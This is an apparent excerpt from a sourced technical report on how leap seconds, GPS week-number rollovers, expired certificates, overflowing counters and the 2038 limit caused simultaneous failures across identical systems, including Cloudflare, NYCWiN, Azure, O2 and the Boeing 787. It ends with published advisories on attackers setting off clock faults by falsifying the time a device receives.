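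Trifork's *A wrinkle in time* (2015) describes the failure of a client's website as this same mixture of the kernel, NTP and Java. Operators' reports mostly fit the list too. In the mailing-list exchange *CPU utilization issue following leap second insertion*, Coulson and Wheeler (2012) described overloaded machines with version 6 of Red Hat's Linux, most of them running Java. Wheeler also suspected a machine with version 5, which used a kernel older than 2.6.22, but he soon withdrew the report. Jan Engelhardt's report fits less well, because he saw no overload on a machine that ran NTP, MySQL and kernel 2.6.37.6, although Stultz later produced the fault in 2.6.37. Engelhardt had checked only the processor load and did not want to run Stultz's test program on a working server, so the timers may have been wrong without noticeably affecting any program.

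These conditions made the failure rare among Linux machines overall but common within a single company. A company that installs the same kernel, NTP settings and database on all its servers will usually meet all three conditions on every server, including spares, or on none.

The next leap second, on 30 June 2015, did much less damage. NDTV's *2015 leap second causes minor disruption to internet services* reports that more than 2,000 network nodes failed at midnight and their traffic had to be rerouted, but the worst of the disruption lasted about five minutes. Early reports also blamed the leap second for trouble at Amazon's cloud service, but Amazon later attributed the problem to an outside network provider. Companies had had three years to install the repaired kernels, and many had tested their systems because they remembered 2012, but it is unclear from the record how much each of these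 helped.

### Cloudflare's negative number

The Linux repair did not stop the wall clock from going back. It only made sure that the kernel's timers went back with it. Any program that measured a duration with the wall clock could still get a negative answer, and at midnight UTC on 1 January 2017 this happened in Cloudflare's DNS software. (DNS is the internet's naming system, which converts a name such as a website's into a numerical address.)

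Some of Cloudflare's customers register another name in place of a numerical address, and Cloudflare has to look up that name before it can answer a query. Graham-Cumming explains in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* that the software passes these lookups to several resolvers in the same data centre. It times each resolver and picks one at random for each lookup, favouring the fast ones. The software was written in Go, which at that time offered no monotonic clock, so it read the wall clock before and after each lookup and subtracted the first reading from the second.

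A lookup normally took a few milliseconds. If one began just before the clock went back and took 10 milliseconds, the program recorded

0.010 − 1.000 = −0.990 seconds

One such value did no harm by itself, because the program smoothed its measurements: it kept a running average for each resolver and moved it a little towards every new result. But several lookups were often in progress at the same time. Suppose the average stands at 10 milliseconds and each new measurement counts for 0.5% (an illustrative figure, not Cloudflare's). The first bad value brings the average down to

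0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−990) = 5.0 milliseconds

the next brings it to about zero, and the one after that to −4.9.

To choose a resolver, the program passed these averages to rand.Int63n, a Go function that returns a random whole number between zero and a given limit. If the limit is negative, the function raises a panic, Go's term for an error that stops the program unless other code catches it. Cloudflare's software caught the panic and kept running, but the lookup in progress failed. Having several resolvers in each data centre gave no protection, because the resolvers were all working properly and the error was in the program that chose between them.

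At the peak, the problem affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, and fewer than 1% of web requests met an error. Only a small number of machines across its 102 data centres had the problem, probably because a machine went wrong only if enough lookups to the same resolver happened to be in progress when the clock stepped back. The same faulty software therefore failed on some machines and not on others, unlike a program that breaks whenever it reads a certain date.

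Engineers received the alert at 00:10 UTC and confirmed the problem at 00:34. By 00:55 they had a fix running on one machine, by 01:03 in one test data centre, and by 01:23 in the data centre with the most errors. They began installing it everywhere at 01:48, and the last failures ended at 06:45. Installing the fix in stages worked well here because the fault was already active, so engineers could tell within a few minutes whether the fix had stopped the failures on the first machine.

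Graham-Cumming calls the repair a one-character fix. It kept negative values out of the selection code and let the program discard its record of a resolver's speed if time had gone backwards. Restarting the DNS software on every server then cleared the values already stored. The 2012 failure had also required clearing stored values. In both failures, the clock was wrong for at most a second, but the software saved a value during that second and kept using it for hours.

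### Spreading the second over a day

Google had avoided the trouble in 2012 with a method called smearing. Its clocks never repeat a second. They run slightly slow for many hours, until they have lost exactly one second and agree with UTC again. APNIC Labs gives an example in which the clock loses a hundredth of a millisecond every second:

1 ÷ 0.00001 = 100,000 seconds, or about 27 hours and 47 minutes

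A shorter smear requires a larger correction to each second. Spreading the leap second over one hour lengthens each second by 1/3600, or about 278 microseconds. Spreading it over 20 hours adds only about 14 microseconds to each second, too little for most software to detect.

Smearing prevents both faults described above because the wall clock never goes back. However, a smeared clock is deliberately wrong for hours and differs from every clock that is not smeared. APNIC Labs notes that there is no single standard method, and that machines that should agree can differ by up to a second.

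If a smear begins 24 hours before the leap second and ends with it, the smeared clock is 0.75 seconds behind after 18 hours. Suppose a server with an ordinary clock then stamps a message 18:00:00.000 and sends it to a smeared server. The message takes 50 milliseconds, so the smeared server records its arrival at 17:59:59.300. Subtracting the two times gives a journey of −0.7 seconds. Two servers with mismatched clocks can produce negative results for most of a day, whereas Cloudflare's fault required a lookup to be in progress at the instant of the step. Centring the smear on the leap second reduces the largest difference from UTC to half a second, but the clocks of two companies that smear at different times can still differ by more than that.

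NTP's protection can make things worse when a client queries both smeared and ordinary servers, because the client discards whichever set of answers is in the minority. Smearing is safe inside a company that controls all its clocks and uses one method throughout, but it is less safe where companies exchange timestamps, as banks and telephone networks do.

Computers could instead count every second that passes and convert to UTC only for display, using a table of past leap seconds. Such a count never goes back or changes speed. However, APNIC Labs points out that nobody can convert a moment several years ahead, because the leap seconds in between have not been announced. The Unix count 2,000,000,000 will mean 03:33:20 UTC on 18 May 2033 however many leap seconds come before it, but a count of elapsed seconds that falls in 2033 has no fixed UTC time until timekeepers have decided on all of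 them.

### The decision to end leap seconds

On 15 October 2026, the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body responsible for UTC, voted at Versailles to stop using leap seconds from 20 May 2027. In 2022 it had agreed to do so by 2035. UTC may now drift up to 3,600 seconds from the Earth's rotation before it needs correcting. Predictions of the Earth's rotation that far ahead are rough, but news reports put this correction, a "leap hour", at least a thousand years away, and Mediasat's *Leap seconds will be scrapped in 2027* (2026) gives about 3,000 years.

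Delegates from 69 countries took part. Britain and Russia opposed the proposal, and Russia was worried about its satellite navigation system, Glonass, according to *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Some astronomers would also have preferred civil time to stay close to the Earth's rotation. The draft text in BIPM's *Projets de résolution* answers that time zones already put many countries more than an hour away from solar time, and that summer time moves clocks by a whole hour every year. (The BIPM, or International Bureau of Weights and Measures, calculates UTC.)

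The conference brought the date forward because the Earth has recently been turning slightly faster. If that continues, timekeepers following the old rule would have to remove a second, called a negative leap second, for the first time. A clock would go from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00, and the Unix count would skip a number. According to the draft, experts at a workshop in March 2025 estimated that the probability of a negative leap second would reach 30% by 2035. Because of this estimate, a supervisory committee fixed the date in the draft at 20 May 2027 when it made its decisions in March 2026 (BIPM, 2026). The earlier text had left 2028 open.

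Linux has long had code for a negative leap second, but no one has ever used it for a real one. Removing a second would cause different faults from adding one. A task scheduled for 23:59:59 would have no such second to run in. If the kernel still failed to update its timers, they would run a second behind the wall clock. A half-second wait would then last a second and a half, which would slow programs down rather than overload the processor.

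An industry standards group tried removing a second and several systems failed, according to a *Wired* report relayed by Emarat Al Youm's *وداعاً للثانية الكبيسة.. العالم يغيّر طريقة ضبط ساعته* (2026). The draft resolution describes critical infrastructure as largely unprepared and estimates that preparing it would cost about as much as the year 2000 repairs did. That estimate deserves some caution because the resolution was written to win votes for the change and the cost of the year 2000 repairs is itself uncertain. The case for acting does not depend on the estimate, though, because cancelling the removal of a second, unlike the arrival of the year 2000, is possible and costs far less than testing every system for it.

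Slovenske novice's *Prestopna sekunda se poslavlja* reports that the conference also ruled out any adjustment before 20 May 2027, which would make the 2016 leap second the last. The January draft did not include this ban.

Ending leap seconds will require changes to some software. Radio time signals, for example, carry the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation in a code designed for values under one second. The draft cites an international agreement that allows until 2035, or 2040 at the latest, to replace equipment that cannot handle larger values. Programs with the same limit will go wrong when the difference exceeds it. That date depends on the Earth's rotation, and nobody can predict it yet.

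## What happens when the GPS week counter returns to zero?

GPS satellites broadcast the time as well as the data for working out a position. Phone networks, power grids, banks and many NTP servers rely on that time. The signal that older receivers use gives a week number instead of the year. This number returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, so the receiver has to work out the year itself. The return to zero in April 2019 shut down a wireless network that New York City had built for its police, fire and other departments. Anyone could have calculated the date of that rollover as early as 1980, whereas leap seconds came with six months' notice.

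### A week number without a year

The satellites send the time in two parts, the week number and the seconds since the week began. The designers gave the week number 10 bits in the 1970s, so it runs from 0 to 1,023, as Septentrio's *All You Need to Know about the GPS / GNSS Week Number Rollover* explains. The official specification has mentioned the rollover since at least 1993. The count began on 6 January 1980, and a full cycle lasts

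1,024 × 7 = 7,168 days, or about 19.6 years

The counter returned to zero on the night of 21 August 1999 and on 6 April 2019, and will next return to zero on 20 November 2038. The 2019 rollover came at 23:59:42 UTC, not midnight, because GPS time has no leap seconds and was by then 18 seconds ahead of UTC. With leap seconds now ending, the 2038 rollover should come at the same time of day.

A U.S. Navy table lists week number 0 for both the week of 22 August 1999 and the week of 7 April 2019. A receiver cannot determine from this number which cycle it is in, according to Microsemi's *GPS Week Rollover Application Note*. If it is running when the counter resets, it can detect the drop from 1,023 to 0 and add a cycle. This does not work if the receiver has been off for a long time. For example, if a receiver last received week 100 in July 2001 and receives week 150 when it next starts, the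 date could be July 2002 or February 2022.

Many makers therefore put a pivot date in the firmware, the software built into the device. The receiver chooses the first week on or after the pivot that matches the broadcast number, much as windowing chooses the century for a two-digit year. Take a pivot at week 1,500, which began on 5 October 2008. On 7 April 2019 the satellites broadcast 0, which matches weeks 0, 1,024, 2,048 and so on. The first of these after the pivot is 2,048, and the receiver calculates

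2,048 × 7 = 14,336 days after 6 January 1980 = 7 April 2019

Suppose instead that after the 1999 rollover the maker simply had the receiver add 1,024 to every week number. This works for almost twenty years. On 7 April 2019 the receiver adds 1,024 to 0 and gets

1,024 × 7 = 7,168 days after 6 January 1980 = 22 August 1999

The date is exactly 1,024 weeks too early. The day of the week and the time of day are still right, because the error is a whole number of weeks. Someone who looks only at the clock will not notice the error.

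### Why the position can still be right

A receiver finds its position by measuring how long signals from several satellites took to reach it. An error of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) adds about a foot to the measured distance (Powers, 2017, *Timing Criticality & GPS 1024 Week Rollover*). If an error of 19.6 years entered this calculation, it would add almost twenty light-years.

A receiver normally does not use the calendar date to calculate its position. The satellites and their orbit data use the same time count, and the receiver needs only the differences between times in that count. Powers, who headed the GPS timing division at the US Naval Observatory, therefore expected positions to stay correct while the dates attached to them went wrong. NovAtel's *OEM4 and OEMV reporting 1994 week roll over* describes a milder symptom in that company's receivers, which keep working past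 their pivot's limit but report the week as a raw number between 0 and 1,023.

But receivers use the date for other tasks, such as predicting which satellites will be overhead later. Some aircraft equipment makes this prediction before an approach to an airport, to check that there will be enough satellites to detect a faulty one. From 02:00 UTC on 5 April 2019, the prediction failed in every Universal Avionics unit with a particular GPS sensor and software version, and pilots could not use those units for GPS approaches. Duncan Aviation's *Why Are My Universal Avionics Units Rejecting GPS Almanac Data?* (2019) attributes the failure to the rollover, although the counter did not return to zero until almost two days later. The failure probably came early because the almanac, a rough timetable of all the satellites' orbits, can have a reference date a few days ahead of the current date.

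### April 2019

Governments had given plenty of warning. A year ahead, the US Department of Homeland Security sent out *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event*, which told owners that some receivers had failed tests and advised them to ask manufacturers about their equipment and update the firmware. Europe's aviation regulator issued a warning in February 2019, and the American one did so three days before the rollover. Most equipment had no problems.

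New York's wireless network, NYCWiN, failed after the rollover. Its roughly 377 transmitters across the city had to stay closely synchronised to pass connections from one to another, and each used a GPS receiver for this. At the rollover, the control centre began to receive alerts that receivers had lost the satellites. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned, describes how the transmitters continued for a while on stored time and location data. As those data expired, the transmitters lost synchronisation and went down one by one overnight. The city did not fully restore the network until 17 April.

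The shared firmware was old and had no fix for the rollover. An update was on sale beforehand, but the contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to visit every site to install it, and it never raised the matter with the city. The network's approaching retirement contributed to the neglect. In January 2016 the city had asked its departments to stop using NYCWiN by June 2019, two months after the rollover. The network had two fully redundant control centres and backup generators, but these didn't help because every transmitter depended on a receiver with the same fault.

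Gartner based its findings on 51 interviews and on documents, without a forensic examination, and describes the rollover as the reported cause. The evidence for that cause is still strong, because the network went down at 7:59 p.m. local time, the minute of the rollover, and its receivers were missing a known fix. But a receiver with only the date wrong should have kept tracking the satellites, so the firmware fault probably affected more than the date.

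City officials played down the effects. While the network was still down, a spokesperson called the outage a "brief software installation period", according to StateScoop's *NYC works to reboot wireless network after GPS update crashed it*. The mayor's office later said there had been "no impacts on city functioning", as quoted in Government Technology's *Audit of NYC Wireless Network Crash Outlines Causes Fixes*. Gartner found that the outage affected about ten agencies. Thousands of traffic lights and dozens of police licence-plate readers also had problems, according to FOX 5 NY's *Wireless network outage affected traffic lights, NYPD license plate readers*.

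Other telephone and data networks had better protection than NYCWiN, whose stored data ran out before morning. Before the rollover, a former network technician told Tom's Guide (*GPS Flaw*, 2019) that telecommunications clocks can run for days without GPS, and that he had monitored the 1999 rollover without seeing any errors. Powers similarly says that a rubidium clock can stay accurate to within a microsecond for up to a week. That gives engineers time to repair the receivers.

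The aviation reports are less certain. Ars Technica's *Somebody forgot to upgrade* reported that flights on up to 15 Boeing 777s and 787s in China were delayed or cancelled, and that a KLM flight from Amsterdam to Bogotá left seven hours late. Flight data confirmed some of the delays, including KLM's, but not their cause. The explanation for the KLM delay came from a Reddit user whose girlfriend was a passenger, and the explanation for the Chinese disruptions came mainly from the Twitter account China Aviation Review, which posted a photograph of a cockpit display showing 22 August 1999. Tom's Guide could not confirm that airlines had grounded the aircraft. Ars Technica called unpatched Honeywell equipment the likely cause. Honeywell's *Service Information Letter Briefing* (2019) shows that the company had sent operators the results of its rollover tests in March.

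The rollover probably affected the photographed aircraft, because the date on its display is exactly the one the calculation above gives. The evidence for the other 14 or so aircraft is weaker. In a pilots' forum thread, *787's with GPS rollover issue grounded* (2019), one participant suspected a false report because the photographed one had flown every day that month, but its reported delay of only four and a half hours is compatible with that. Another participant suggested that airlines might ground an aircraft whose position was correct because its receiver, if it had to restart in flight with the wrong date, could take a very long time to find the satellites again.

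A participant in the same thread wrote that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology learned of a rollover fault from its equipment supplier after the rollover date and stopped launching weather balloons on 8 April. The thread gives no official statement to support this. The evidence is better for a failure in the United States, where 19 automatic coastal and marine weather stations stopped working until staff could visit them, according to an article in the science magazine *Eos* quoted by Inglis (2019) in *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7*.

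### The date fixed in the firmware

A pivot date in the firmware postpones the rollover failure until 1,024 weeks after the pivot. The receiver with its pivot at 5 October 2008 passes April 2019 without trouble, but on 21 May 2028 its date will jump back to October 2008. The Department of Homeland Security gave the example of a device that counts from the day its firmware was created. Owners seldom know that date. NovAtel moved its pivot forward from time to time, and each new firmware version then worked for another 10 to 18 years.

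Powers lists several receivers that failed well before April 2019. One, an older receiver at the Naval Observatory, failed in December 2014. The table gives three later cases from his list and one from Tom's Guide, Apple's iPhone 5. If each device used a pivot of this kind, the last column shows roughly where its maker had set it.

| Device | Failure or deadline | 1,024 weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
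| EndRun receivers with a Trimble GPS engine | 14 February 2016 | 30 June 1996 |
| Motorola Oncore UT+ with older firmware | 14 August 2016 | 29 December 1996 |
| Older NovAtel GPS engine | 22 July 2017 | 6 December 1997 |
| Apple iPhone 5 without the update | 3 November 2019 | 19 March 2000 |

Apple warned in late October 2019 that web browsing, online storage and maps would stop working properly without the update. The deadline came 30 weeks after the public rollover, when an owner could reasonably have thought the danger had passed.

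Pivot dates therefore spread the failures of different models over many years, so fewer devices fail on any one day. If an owner has a hundred receivers of the same model with the same firmware, all hundred still fail together. A spare from another maker, with a different pivot, would keep working. However, owners can no longer use the published rollover date to know when to be ready. NovAtel sent its customers a notice in the spring of 2017, but many did not check it before July. There is also no central list of the dates. According to *2017 Public Interface Control Working Group and Forum*, the US Air Force office responsible for the GPS specification did not know what software every receiver was running.

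Powers recommends testing with a GPS simulator, which produces artificial signals for any chosen date. A test for April 2019 alone would miss a pivot that runs out in 2028. But a receiver with a fixed pivot gives correct dates up to its limit and dates 1,024 weeks too early after it, so a tester can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range. The tester first simulates a date halfway through the next 1,024 weeks. If the receiver gives the correct date, the limit is in the later half, and if not, it is in the earlier half. The tester then repeats the test on that half. Ten tests are enough to find the week, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The tester has to clear the receiver's stored date between tests, or the receiver may use it to choose the cycle. Most owners have no simulator and have to ask the manufacturer.

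### The gpsd fault of October 2021

In October 2021, a bug in gpsd threatened to cause a similar jump, although the next rollover was 17 years away. Gpsd is a free program that reads GPS receivers and can pass their time to an NTP server. Edge (2021) explains in *A GPSD time warp* how the program's check for wrong dates came to produce a wrong date.

The check used the number of leap seconds as a rough guide to the date. GPS time was 18 seconds ahead of UTC, and gpsd's maintainer, Gary Miller, assumed that another leap second would raise this to 19 by the end of 2022. If a receiver reported a later week while the difference was still below 19, the program took the week to be wrong and subtracted 1,024. But Miller made a mistake in calculating the week number for 31 December 2022. He wrote 2180, which is the week of 17 October 2021, when the correct number was 2242. In the following week the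 program would calculate

2,181 − 1,024 = 1,157

and week 1,157 began on 10 March 2002.

Even with the right number, the program would have failed at the start of 2023, because no leap second came in 2022 and the check would have begun to subtract 1,024 weeks. Stephen Williams, who reported the fault in July 2021, had pointed out that the leap second might not come.

Miller had added the check in October 2019 to prevent false errors in the project's tests, but he placed it where it also affected live signals. The tests did not catch the fault because they compare recordings from many GPS devices with the correct results for each (Murray, 2021, *Re*), and past recordings do not contain future dates. Williams found it by testing the new code in his own version of gpsd. Miller removed the check within three days and warned the project's mailing list two days later (Miller, 2021, *GPSD time will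 jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180 (23-October-2021)*).

Official warnings came much later. *GPS Daemon (GPSD) Rollover Bug* (2021), from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, appeared on 21 October, three days before the bug would take effect. It named versions 3.20 to 3.22 as faulty and said that NTP servers using them might return to March 2002. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Bug Fix for the GPS Daemon (GPSD) Software* (2021) lists the same versions but gives 3 March 2002, a week too early. The U.S. Coast Guard's *CGSIC Bulletin* (2021) also named ntpd, the standard NTP program, but the faulty code was only in gpsd. Operators still using version 3.19 or older were safe because they had not updated.

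A server that accepted the wrong date could have caused problems for other systems. Tok (2021) points out in *Keeping Track of Time* that one-time passcodes and Kerberos, a common log-in system for company networks, both stop working when clocks disagree too much.

Little of this happened. Marco, in *NTP (GPSd)*, had warned the volunteers who run the NTP Pool, and several of them watched its servers that night. One saw five servers switch from their own reference clocks to taking the time from other servers. Another found two that might have been affected, one in the United States and one in Britain. Two days later, Miller wrote that "the world did not fall apart". These were informal checks of public servers, so they would not have revealed a failure inside a company.

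NTP's majority check probably helped here, although it had not helped in the leap-second failures. The time itself was wrong, and only on servers with a faulty version of gpsd, so the other servers easily outvoted them. If most of a client's servers had run the faulty version, the client could have rejected the correct time. One operator noted that a server could also have accepted the wrong date if it restarted and read its GPS receiver before it received the time from the other servers.

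### Thirteen bits

Newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which runs from 0 to 8,191. A full cycle lasts about 157 years, so the first rollover will be in 2137. The older signal sends only the last ten bits of the same count. When those ten bits returned to 0 on 7 April 2019, a receiver using a newer signal could read the full number, 2,048, without having to determine the cycle.

Older receivers do not benefit, because they cannot decode the new message and the satellites still send the old one in its original format. Some cannot accept new firmware. Recent devices are not necessarily safe either. Tom's Guide reported that devices from the past decade used the 13-bit counter, but later added the warning about the iPhone 5, which went on sale in 2012. In 2021, some satellites still did not send the new message.

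The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* tells owners of devices that use only the older signal to expect the next rollover on 20 November 2038. A receiver with a pivot date in its firmware will fail on some other day. If its maker sets the pivot in October 2026, the receiver will pass the 2038 rollover without trouble and fail in May 2046.

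## Which other timers cause mass failure, and can someone set them off on purpose?

Identical systems can also fail together because of a mistake in a date calculation, an expired certificate or a faulty counter that measures running time. A date error stopped part of Microsoft's cloud service in 2012, and an expired certificate stopped mobile networks in several countries in 2018. Boeing found a faulty counter in the 787 airliner during laboratory tests. All three faults were accidental, but an attacker who can falsify a device's clock can trigger a date-related fault early, and some people have written software that does damage on a chosen date.

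### A certificate dated 29 February 2013

Windows Azure, as Microsoft's cloud service was then called, rented out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. Microsoft grouped the servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own control software, to keep faults from spreading between clusters. Each virtual machine ran a small program, the guest agent, that connected it to the server. When the agent started, it first created a certificate, a file that holds an encryption key and the key's start and expiry dates.

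Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) explains that the agent calculated the certificate's end date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the agent could not create the certificate and stopped. The code gives a valid date on the other 1,460 days of a four-year cycle.

The fault took effect at midnight UTC. Virtual machines that were already running had their certificates and kept working, but new ones failed. Many clusters were in the middle of a software update and hit the fault immediately, while others were affected more slowly.

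The automatic repair system then spread the failure. Each server waited 25 minutes for the guest agent to connect and then restarted the virtual machine. After three failed attempts, or 75 minutes, the software treated the server's hardware as faulty. It took the server out of use and recreated its virtual machines on other servers, where they needed new certificates and failed in the same way. Suppose that each withdrawn server sends eight virtual machines to eight different servers (an illustrative figure). The first server drops out after 75 minutes, eight more after 150, 64 more after 225 and 512 more after 300:

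1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585

One new virtual machine then puts more than half the cluster out of use, although all the hardware works. The failure cascades because the repair system moves work to spare servers that have the same fault.

Microsoft had set a limit on how many servers in a cluster could be out of use before the control software stopped all automatic repairs and updates there and left staff to decide what to do. The first clusters reached the limit 75 minutes after midnight UTC, and engineers found the bug 83 minutes later. Microsoft then, for the first time, stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available with reduced capacity.

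The engineers tried their correction in a test cluster and then in one working cluster before installing it everywhere. Seven clusters had only just begun the update and needed a different repair, which combined older server software with a corrected guest agent. Staff tested this combination on one server, where the virtual machines started normally, but they did not test network connections. To save time, they then installed it on all the servers in the seven clusters at once. The package included a network component incompatible with the older software, so every virtual machine in those clusters went offline, including those that had been healthy. All services were working again about 34 hours after the first failure.

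A staged installation would probably have limited this second outage to a few servers, because the new fault appeared immediately. Microsoft promised better tests for date errors and a repair system that could distinguish software faults from broken hardware.

### The certificate inside the phone network

A certificate with a correct end date also stops working when that date arrives. This deliberately limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but someone has to replace the certificate before it expires. At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks to manage phones' data connections as the phones move around.

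The British operator O2 lost its data services, and its customers at times could not make calls or receive messages. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, O2 had 25 million direct customers and the outage lasted almost 23 hours. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a working fix. They then restored services gradually, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network.

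Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) attributes the failures to two versions of the software, used in multiple countries. Tech Monitor (2018) estimates the number of countries at 11. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that tens of millions of O2 and SoftBank (Japan) subscribers lost mobile data, while Telstra, an Australian operator that also buys from Ericsson, had no trouble.

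The certificate was hardcoded, meaning it was part of the program rather than a separate file that an operator could easily replace. Nobody had told O2 that the certificate posed a risk. O2's acceptance tests checked whether new software worked, and this software worked until 04:30 that morning.

Ofcom found that O2 had met its legal duties and could not feasibly have done more beforehand. The second finding is open to question, because engineers preparing for the year 2000 routinely set test clocks forward, and a similar test would have exposed the expiry if it had gone far enough ahead. However, O2 would have had to choose the test date without knowing that the certificate existed, and a certificate's end date, unlike that of a GPS rollover, can't be worked out from a public rule. Asking the supplier, who can read the date in the certificate, takes much less work. Ofcom now expects operators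 to get assurances about how their suppliers manage certificates.

### The Boeing 787 and its 248 days

The fault in the Boeing 787 depended on how long the aircraft's generator control units had been powered, not on a calendar date. A counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power and puts the unit into a failsafe mode, according to a directive from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in the Federal Register (2015). If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, all four would enter this mode together. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight, and the pilots could lose control.

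The directive does not give the counter's size or unit, but the figure fits a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second. Such a count runs out after 2³¹ steps:

2³¹ = 2,147,483,648 hundredths of a second = 21,474,836.48 seconds

21,474,836.48 ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days

A failsafe mode makes sense when one control unit has a fault and the other three can carry on, but it provides no protection when all four have the same counter and started at the same time.

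Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and the directive mentions no case in service. The FAA nevertheless put the rule into force without the usual period for public comment. Airlines had to switch off each aircraft's power at least every 120 days, a one-hour job that the FAA priced at $85. An aircraft that missed one switch-off would still have been just within the limit when the next was due, at 240 days.

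The switch-offs cleared the counters but did not fix the fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required corrected software in each aircraft's six generator control units within a year, after which the switch-offs could end. At the time, the rule covered 55 US-registered aircraft, up from 28 in 2015.

### The last second of 32-bit time

A counter with the same number of bits lasts a hundred times longer if it counts whole seconds instead of hundredths. For decades, Unix and many later systems stored the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds from the start of 1970. The highest value it can hold is

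2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds = 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds

which is 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later the counter rolls over to −2,147,483,648, and the computer calculates the date as 13 December 1901. The count follows UTC, so this will happen everywhere at once.

A 64-bit count fixes this and lasts about 292 billion years. Most new computers already use one. The hard part is changing all the programs, shared libraries and file formats that still have room for only 32 bits. Pedro Umbelino, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, points out that even a 64-bit computer can fail if it runs an old 32-bit program or reads an old data format. Umbelino also writes in *Forward to the Past* (2026) that every 32-bit Linux system with a kernel older than version 5.6, released in 2020, has the problem.

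Some failures will come early, as they did with the year 2000. A fifteen-year loan that begins in October 2026 ends in 2041, so a 32-bit program can already store the wrong end date.

Programmers have known about the 2038 limit since at least September 1999, when the developers of Boa, a small web server for cheap devices, mentioned it on their year 2000 compliance page. They stopped maintaining the program in 2005, but manufacturers had built it into routers, cameras, printers and industrial control panels, and many of these devices are still in use.

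### How much equipment has the fault

Umbelino searched for affected equipment that anyone can reach over the internet. Most systems do not reveal what kind of clock they use, so he had to infer it from other information:

| Equipment | Number found | Evidence of the 2038 fault |
|---|---|---|
| NTP servers | About 200,000 that reveal enough about their software, from a sample of 1.5 million | Almost 60% run a 32-bit operating system |
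| Apache web servers on Debian Linux | About 900,000 | An estimated 76,000 are 32-bit, based on the software's age and Debian's user statistics |
| Boa web servers | About 500,000 | Boa almost always runs on 32-bit systems |
| Fuel tank gauges | 5,000 to 10,000 | He suspects most and has confirmed some |

These are mostly counts of 32-bit systems, not of devices that will break. Some have a newer kernel, some will only show a wrong date, and owners will replace many before 2038. But the search could not cover equipment that is not connected to the internet, which may be the larger part. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that Umbelino has confirmed effects in cars, routers, printers, smart televisions, alarms, smartwatches and e-book readers, but it does not say how many models he tested or how many had no fault.

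Early estimates for embedded chips before the year 2000 turned out far too high, which is a reason for caution. Many of those chips never used a date. The devices in Umbelino's search are more likely to have the fault, because their type of operating system counts seconds even if the device's main job doesn't require a date. It is still unclear how many would stop doing that job.

Umbelino argues that the work ahead is far larger than for the year 2000, partly because the number of connected devices has grown from about 50 million to over 30 billion. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because devices with the same software can share a fix if the manufacturer still exists and the devices can accept an update. Where owners have to replace the hardware, the cost rises with the number of devices. Umbelino roughly estimates that replacing 50,000 tank gauges would cost $1 billion to $1.8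 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each, and take three to six years. The work includes permits, emptying schedules, calibration and inspection, and the number of technicians who can do it is limited.

### Attackers who change the clock

A device with the 2038 fault fails when its clock reaches the limit, even if the clock is wrong. Umbelino and Trey Darley, another security researcher, started the Epochalypse Project to draw attention to this. They argue that manufacturers should treat the fault as a present security flaw, because an attacker can falsify the NTP or GPS time a device receives, or set its clock directly where the device allows it. In the abstract of a 2025 talk at hack.lu, a security conference in Luxembourg, they write that a capable attacker can trigger the fault on any day. Umbelino reports that in his company's laboratory, false time has crashed systems, corrupted logs and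 locked users out of devices.

Official databases of security flaws began to list such faults in 2025. One of the first entries, *CVE-2025-1235* (2025) from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in a network switch. A user with few privileges can set the switch's date to 19 January 2038, after which it returns to 1 January 1970 instead of 1901.

The best-documented cases involve automatic tank gauges, which measure fuel levels and detect leaks at petrol stations, hospitals, airports and power plants. CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025) warns that an attacker can change the system time on one manufacturer's gauges, causing log-in errors and making the device unavailable. CISA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity. The manufacturer had a fix ready, and CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw.

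A month later, CISA's *Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025) covered another maker's gauge, which is used worldwide. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-55067 Detail*, the gauge's clock jumps back to 13 December 1901, which disrupts log-ins, access to past records and leak detection. The manufacturer had already fixed a separate flaw in the gauge, but had not yet released a fix for the clock rollover when the UAE Cyber Security Council's *ICS Advisory* (2025) appeared at the end of October.

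In June 2026, CISA and seven other federal agencies warned that intruders were breaking into US tank gauges over the internet and changing their settings. The warning covers weak or built-in passwords and other software flaws, but does not mention falsified time or 2038. An intruder who can already give a gauge commands has little need to tamper with its clock. Clock attacks are more useful against a device that is otherwise well protected but accepts the time from anyone. So far, the public evidence for clock attacks comes from laboratories.

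An attacker can make one gauge fail by changing its clock, but to make thousands fail together, they would have to reach each one or corrupt a shared time source. NTP's majority check guards against one false server, but a device that relies on a single server or a GPS receiver has no other source to check the time against. Taking devices off the public internet, as CISA recommends, blocks many attacks but does not stop a false GPS signal or fix the 2038 fault.

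In *Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise drifting clocks, false corrections and the 2038 rollover in data from energy equipment. The program checks each device's timestamps on their own and against those of connected devices. In their main test, it found 92% of the faults, and 94% of its alarms were correct.

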